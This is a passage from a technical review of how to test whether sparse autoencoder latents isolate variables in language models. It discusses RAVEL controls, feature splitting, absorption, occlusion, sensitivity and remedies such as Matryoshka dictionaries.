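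The perfect-dictionary check has no equivalent for RAVEL, because the artificial data comes with no language model to edit. However, Chanin ran RAVEL on the shuffled decoder and the random autoencoder, and both scored 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the original. RAVEL passes this check, but the check is easy because a bad enough reconstruction lowers the score by itself. The frozen baselines are harder to tell apart from a real dictionary because they have learned to reconstruct.

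### Whether another training run finds the same latents

A dictionary can pass RAVEL without its individual latents being reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens and matched their latents one to one. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents trained on 5 million tokens closely matched those in the 500-million-token version, rising to 29 per cent at 50 million tokens. RAVEL scores did not rise consistently with the amount of data.

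Even with more data, separate training runs may not fully agree on features. Chanin cites earlier work in which two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30 per cent of their features. Low agreement doesn't invalidate a RAVEL score, because different latents can span the same directions. Low agreement does matter when a researcher claims to have found "the country latent", since another run might divide the same information differently.

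### The controls a sound test needs

Each control below guards against a specific mistake:

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Score an edit that changes nothing and a swap of the whole state | A useless edit scores well because many pairs share values |
| Run the network on the plain reconstruction, and repeat the edit with the error added back | Damage from reconstruction looks like an effect of the swap |
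| Run a supervised method at the same site | The dictionary gets the blame for a variable that the site doesn't hold |
| Try the supervised method on an untrained network and a nonsensical variable | The reference computes the variable itself |
| Freeze the decoder, keeping the data and selection method the same | Learned directions get the credit for what the labels and mask achieved |
| Freeze the encoder | A concept matches some latent only because the dictionary is large |
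| Limit the number of latents the edit can change | Many poorly aligned latents add up to a good edit |
| Run the encoder on labelled examples | A latent has the right direction but never fires |
| Shuffle the decoder directions | The score ignores what the latents write into the state |
| Score a perfect dictionary on artificial data, including features it lacks | The measure ranks worse dictionaries above better ones |
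| Test on new entities and new wordings | The mask has memorised its training pairs |
| Repeat the selection and the test with new seeds | Noise looks like a difference between dictionaries |
| Train the autoencoder again with new seeds | A result depends on one lucky training run |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately. Training each autoencoder of the size they used takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. The comparison is harder for someone testing a public autoencoder, because they would have to repeat the original training, often on far more text. The checks on reconstruction, inactive latents and shuffled directions don't require training a new autoencoder, and a RAVEL run takes 20 to 40 minutes on an H100.

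## Finding out why a dictionary fails to isolate a variable

When a supervised method isolates a variable at some site and a sparse autoencoder does not, the fault usually lies with the autoencoder or with how the researcher selected its latents. Several faults produce the same low score but need different remedies. The order of the checks below matters because later ones are hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed.

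| Possible fault | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstruction loses the variable | The network answers wrongly on the plain reconstruction | More active latents, or training text that contains the variable |
| Many latents share the variable | Detection improves when a classifier can use more latents | Swap the whole group |
| A stronger variable hides it | The stronger variable has latents of its own and the weaker one has few | Subtract the stronger variable and retrain, or change the site |
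| A latent stays off when it should fire | A probe detects the variable on inputs where the latent is zero | A Matryoshka dictionary |
| The variable has several dimensions | A subspace works, but no single direction does | Swap groups of latents, or train latents that are subspaces |

### Knowledge lost in the reconstruction

The quickest check is to run the network on the plain reconstruction, with no swap, and see whether it still gives the right answers. The reconstruction error is no substitute for this, as Chaudhary and Geiger's figures for GPT-2 Small show. The table gives the average squared error and the share of country prompts that the network still completed correctly:

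| Autoencoder | Layer 1: error | Layer 1: correct | Layer 5: error | Layer 5: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (OpenAI) | 152 | 95% | 644 | 88% |
| ReLU | 551 | 56% | 937 | 77% |
| End-to-end | 2,245 | 67% | 2,353 | 83% |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 2,130 | 1% | 2,383 | 84% |

In layer 1, the two end-to-end autoencoders had similar errors, but one preserved two-thirds of the network's information about countries and the other only 1 per cent, which may be a measurement problem. In layer 5, both had about two and a half times the error of the ReLU autoencoder but preserved more of this information.

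Suppose a state is $(10, 1)$ and later layers use only the second number. A dictionary that reconstructs it as $(10, 0)$ loses the only number those layers use, yet its squared error is 1, compared with 9 for a dictionary that keeps that number and reconstructs the state as $(7, 1)$. Braun and colleagues warn that training on squared error may therefore waste much of an autoencoder's limited capacity on unimportant features.

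If the network fails on the reconstructed states, the next step is to train a new probe on them. If the probe can't recover the country either, the dictionary has probably dropped it. If the probe succeeds, the information is still there, but perhaps not in a form the later layers can use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this distinction about its own training method, which protects the information that newly fitted probes can recover. That guarantee doesn't cover the network's fixed later layers, and it doesn't imply that a few latents hold the concept.

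Adding the reconstruction error back protects the other attributes, but only a better dictionary can put the missing variable into the latents. The training text seems to matter a lot. On name completion, the ReLU autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained preserved the network's performance well when trained on task sentences, but not when trained on web text.

### A variable spread over many latents

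As dictionaries get larger and sparser, several narrow latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case from a Gemma Scope autoencoder, where one latent responds to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another to those that begin with a capital "L".

One way to detect splitting is to train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. An extra latent counts as a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In the cases inspected, the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1.

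This kind of splitting does little harm once the researcher knows about it. Swapping only the lowercase latent would leave "London" unchanged, but swapping both latents would cover every word, and a trained mask can select both.

Over-splitting is more awkward because the resulting latents have no recognisable meaning. In the name-completion task, the order of the two names has only two values, but Makelov and colleagues found that their autoencoders split it into ten or more latents in the queries of one name mover head in layer 10. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same name order. The groups hardly overlapped, and nothing else seemed to connect the sentences within a group. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds or on different sentences learned similar latents more often than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the effect.

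They reproduced it with artificial states that form two clusters in 100 dimensions. The centres lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a distance of 2, and every dimension has random noise with a variance of 1. The obvious dictionary has one latent per cluster, but both latents lie along the same line. At best, they leave an average squared error of 99 from the noise in the other 99 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 partly random latents can also reconstruct some of the noise, and achieved a lower total loss across the range of penalties they tested. More data would not change this, because the comparison estimates the loss for unlimited data.

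Whether over-splitting matters depends on how the test selects latents. If ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the sentences with Mary first, each has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, for an F1 score of 0.18. A search for latents with high F1 scores would reject all ten. Choosing latents separately for each sentence could still succeed by removing one latent and adding another, because only one of the ten is active at a time. This may be why Makelov and colleagues could edit the name order with a few latents despite the over-splitting.

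Redundancy can also show up when a researcher deletes a latent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zeroed latents that respond to a single token. With Llama Scope autoencoders, the token's rank among the network's predictions ended up within a factor of two of its original value 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Latents from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK autoencoders were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training recipe causes the difference, since the activation function doesn't explain it. Deletion results from one family of autoencoders therefore don't reliably predict the results for another.

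### A stronger variable at the same site

The queries of a single name mover head contain the names of both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders learned latents for most of the indirect objects and very few of the subjects. The researchers tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, a hundredfold range of L1 penalties and 100,000 training sentences. At best, 85 per cent of the names had a latent that identified them as the indirect object with an F1 score of at least 0.5. At most 22 of the 216 names, about 10 per cent, had a latent that identified them as the subject with the same accuracy.

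Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. In their supervised dictionary, the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, which suggested that the larger signal was hiding the smaller one. To test this, they subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the indirect object's vector from every state:

$$h_\alpha = h - \alpha\, u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}$$

They then trained new autoencoders on the altered states. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, fewer indirect objects had their own latent and more subjects did. The autoencoder could evidently learn subject latents at this site once the competing signal was weaker.

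A short calculation shows one way in which size can matter. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $a$ at right angles to everything else in the state. Without a latent for it, the squared error is $a^2$. With one, the best activation under an L1 penalty $\lambda$ is $a - \lambda/2$, as long as this is positive, and the loss falls by

$$\Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

With $\lambda = 4$, a latent for a feature of length 3 lowers the loss by 1, while a latent for a feature of length 2 doesn't lower it. This threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in length between the names was small and few subjects had latents even under weak penalties. Makelov and colleagues also built artificial states from pairs of random vectors with the same average lengths as the two kinds of name. The shorter vectors were again harder to recover, but this gap disappeared once they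 lowered the required F1 score far enough.

An autoencoder can also miss a variable because it is rare. On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered mainly the common features. Subtracting the stronger variable requires labels for it, so this is more useful for diagnosis than as a general remedy. If the weaker variable has relatively longer vectors in a supervised dictionary at another site, it makes sense to test there instead.

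### A latent that stays off when it should fire

A latent may respond to most of the right inputs but miss some. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detects tokens beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the network can spell the word and a linear probe detects its first letter. Instead, a latent that responds to various forms of "short" fires.

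This second latent also supplies the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting it affected the network's preference for the correct letter by far more than deleting any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

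They call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Let $p$ be a unit direction for "starts with S", and let $c$, at right angles to it, be a unit direction for everything else about "short". The state for "short" is $p + c$. A dictionary can describe it in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active latents on "short" | L1 penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions $p$ and $c$ | Two, each at 1 | 2 | 0 |
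| Directions $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | One, at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 0 |

The second dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, but it can make an intervention fail. Suppose a researcher replaces the S latent's value on "short" with its value on "dog". Both values are zero, so the network still outputs S. Swapping the "short" latent instead would remove the S along with the rest of the word.

The same could happen with cities. If a latent for Paris absorbed "Europe", swapping the general Europe latent would leave Paris in Europe, and swapping the Paris latent would change the city's country and language as well as its continent. Training a mask on other cities would give no signal to select the Paris latent, so absorption could also make an edit fail on new cities.

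Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction. To measure absorption in language models, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the latents for a first letter, including any splits.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are off but a linear probe detects the letter.
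3. Estimate how much deleting each active latent would lower the network's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count an absorption if the most important latent points at least slightly in the probe's direction and clearly outweighs the next one.

The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. It was above zero in every autoencoder tested, and higher in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to another token.

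The term also has a second, nearly opposite meaning. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, a general latent takes the place of the specific ones. Their model gives each member of a family, such as apple among fruits, a shared direction $v$ plus its own direction at right angles, with length $\alpha$. When $k$ members are present, separate latents reconstruct the state exactly at a sparsity cost of $\lambda k$. A single family latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The family latent is therefore cheaper when

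$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five. When only one member is present, the family latent never gives a lower loss. A hidden state at the end of a city's name usually concerns one city, so this kind of merging should be less of a problem in RAVEL than the kind Chanin and colleagues describe.

The formula predicted the change correctly in all 30 artificial settings, but that test compares the same two strategies as the formula, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK autoencoders are better evidence, and they switched strategies near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also pushed the states of Pythia 160M along family directions, which made the family's name more likely. Pushing along a member's direction had the same median effect, so the experiment found a subspace for the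 family and its members but did not isolate the family.

The problem is worse when two features always occur together in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can then reliably separate them without further assumptions. If "France" and "French" were always active together, a single latent for both would reconstruct the states perfectly. The remedy is training text in which one occurs without the other, such as sentences about Brussels or Montreal.

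### Sensitivity

Absorption is one reason a latent misses inputs, but a researcher can look for misses without knowing the cause. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collect 15 texts that activate a latent and have a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, because a bad description could make a good latent look insensitive.

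They applied this to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain these failures. Human judges found 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it.

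Most interpretable latents therefore passed. But Tian and colleagues tested only latents that were common enough and still fired on shortened examples, which excluded 79 per cent of the latents at this size. Average sensitivity also fell across seven designs as dictionaries grew. An insensitive latent causes the same problem in a swap as an absorbed one, because the swap copies a zero from some inputs where the variable is present.

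### A poor encoder or a poor dictionary

A latent can also stay off because the encoder made a mistake, even though the dictionary contains the right direction. To tell encoder faults from dictionary faults, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, keep the learned directions and replace the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for a sparse code for each state. They run the same search with the true directions, which they know because the data are artificial, as an upper reference point. The encoder was at fault if the search does well with the learned directions, and the dictionary was at fault if it does well only with the true ones.

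On combinations of features missing from the training data, the search did substantially better than the encoder with the same learned directions. This fits BeFOND's good RAVEL results, although repeated revision alone didn't explain those. A better search wouldn't prevent absorption, however. In the "short" example, the sparsest code for the state uses only the absorbing latent, so a perfect search for a sparse code would find that one.

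### A variable with more than one dimension

Each latent contributes a single direction, but a variable may need several. Suppose the network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Activations can't be negative, but four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, are enough to reach every point. A point halfway between two axes needs two latents at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. A fifth latent pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to 1, so training favours adding more latents around the circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses this effect and proposes latents that are whole subspaces. It reports less splitting and absorption with them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

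A researcher can check whether a variable needs more than one dimension by training distributed alignment search with different numbers of dimensions. If one dimension fails and several succeed, a single latent would be expected to fail too. For most attributes in RAVEL, large subspaces worked best.

Other researchers question whether a sparse description suits the whole state. Deng, Jin and colleagues suggest in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* that part of the state is dense and confined to a few dimensions, and they add a small linear layer beside the autoencoder to represent it. Mixtures of factor analyzers do not assume that the same directions apply to every state.

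### Can a few latents express the supervised subspace?

A more direct test starts from the subspace that a supervised method has already found. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, presented at ICML in 2026, measures how much of that subspace's effect a small set of latents can reproduce. A swap restricted to a few latents of a fixed autoencoder is trained to match the swap made in the supervised subspace. The main score is the performance of the restricted swap divided by that of the supervised one.

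A high ratio is not enough, because other latents might do equally well. The diagnostic therefore repeats the measurement with random sets of the same size. In these invented results, the ratio is identical for both tasks:

| | Multiple-choice position | City attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised swap | 80% | 80% |
| 20 selected latents | 72% | 72% |
| 20 random latents | 35% | 70% |
| Selected latents divided by supervised swap | 90% | 90% |
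| Share of the supervised gain over random latents | 82% | 20% |

The last row shows that, for the position, the selected latents achieve most of the supervised swap's improvement over randomly chosen latents. For the city attribute, almost any 20 latents would have worked about as well as the selected ones.

At some sites, the selected latents clearly beat random sets on multiple-choice questions, but on RAVEL random sets could do as well. One likely reason is that RAVEL's scores have a high floor, which also raised the scores of random subspaces in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A good RAVEL score therefore doesn't establish that the selected latents represent the attribute unless random sets of the same size score much lower.

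The diagnostic also tests the selection method on 16 artificial problems where the right latents are known. When the problems included misleading latents that correlated with the right ones, choosing latents to imitate the supervised swap found exactly the right set, while a learned mask and selection by difference in means failed. So some poor results with masks may come from the selection method rather than the dictionary, though how often this happens can't be determined from artificial problems.

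A companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, finds that two properties of the dictionary are good predictors of the ratio, even before the imitation is run. One is how closely the best latents' directions align with the supervised subspace. The other is their stable rank, roughly the number of distinct directions they cover, which is 1 for two identical directions and 2 for two at right angles. Together they predicted the ratio at new sites with an $R^2$ of 0.89. Network size gave an $R^2$ of −2.00, which is worse than always guessing the average.

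### Which remedies have worked

Training on sentences from the task most clearly improves control, at least in the name-completion study, and the gated and TopK designs improved the results further. But occlusion and over-splitting both appeared in autoencoders trained on task sentences, so suitable data don't prevent them. Makelov and colleagues compared the newer designs on edits to the indirect object and the name order but not the subject, so their results can't show whether those designs overcome occlusion. TopK doesn't prevent absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B.

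Matryoshka dictionaries are the best-supported remedy for absorption, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) attributes their success to nested reconstructions. If the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is not, the S latent has to fire on "short" to keep the first reconstruction accurate. *Tree SAE* (2026) and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both find less splitting and absorption with this design, though it doesn't remove them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that a softer form of absorption remains, in which a general latent fires, but not at the right strength. It suggests that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one.

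Less absorption did not reliably mean better isolation in the RAVEL results for C²R and Matryoshka dictionaries. Trained masks may already compensate for faults such as absorption by selecting many latents. If so, the benefit of reducing those faults should be clearer in tests that limit the number of latents. Subspace latents or a separate dense component might also help to isolate attributes such as country. Both ideas are still conjectures, and the sparse decomposability test, with its random sets, would be a good way to test them.
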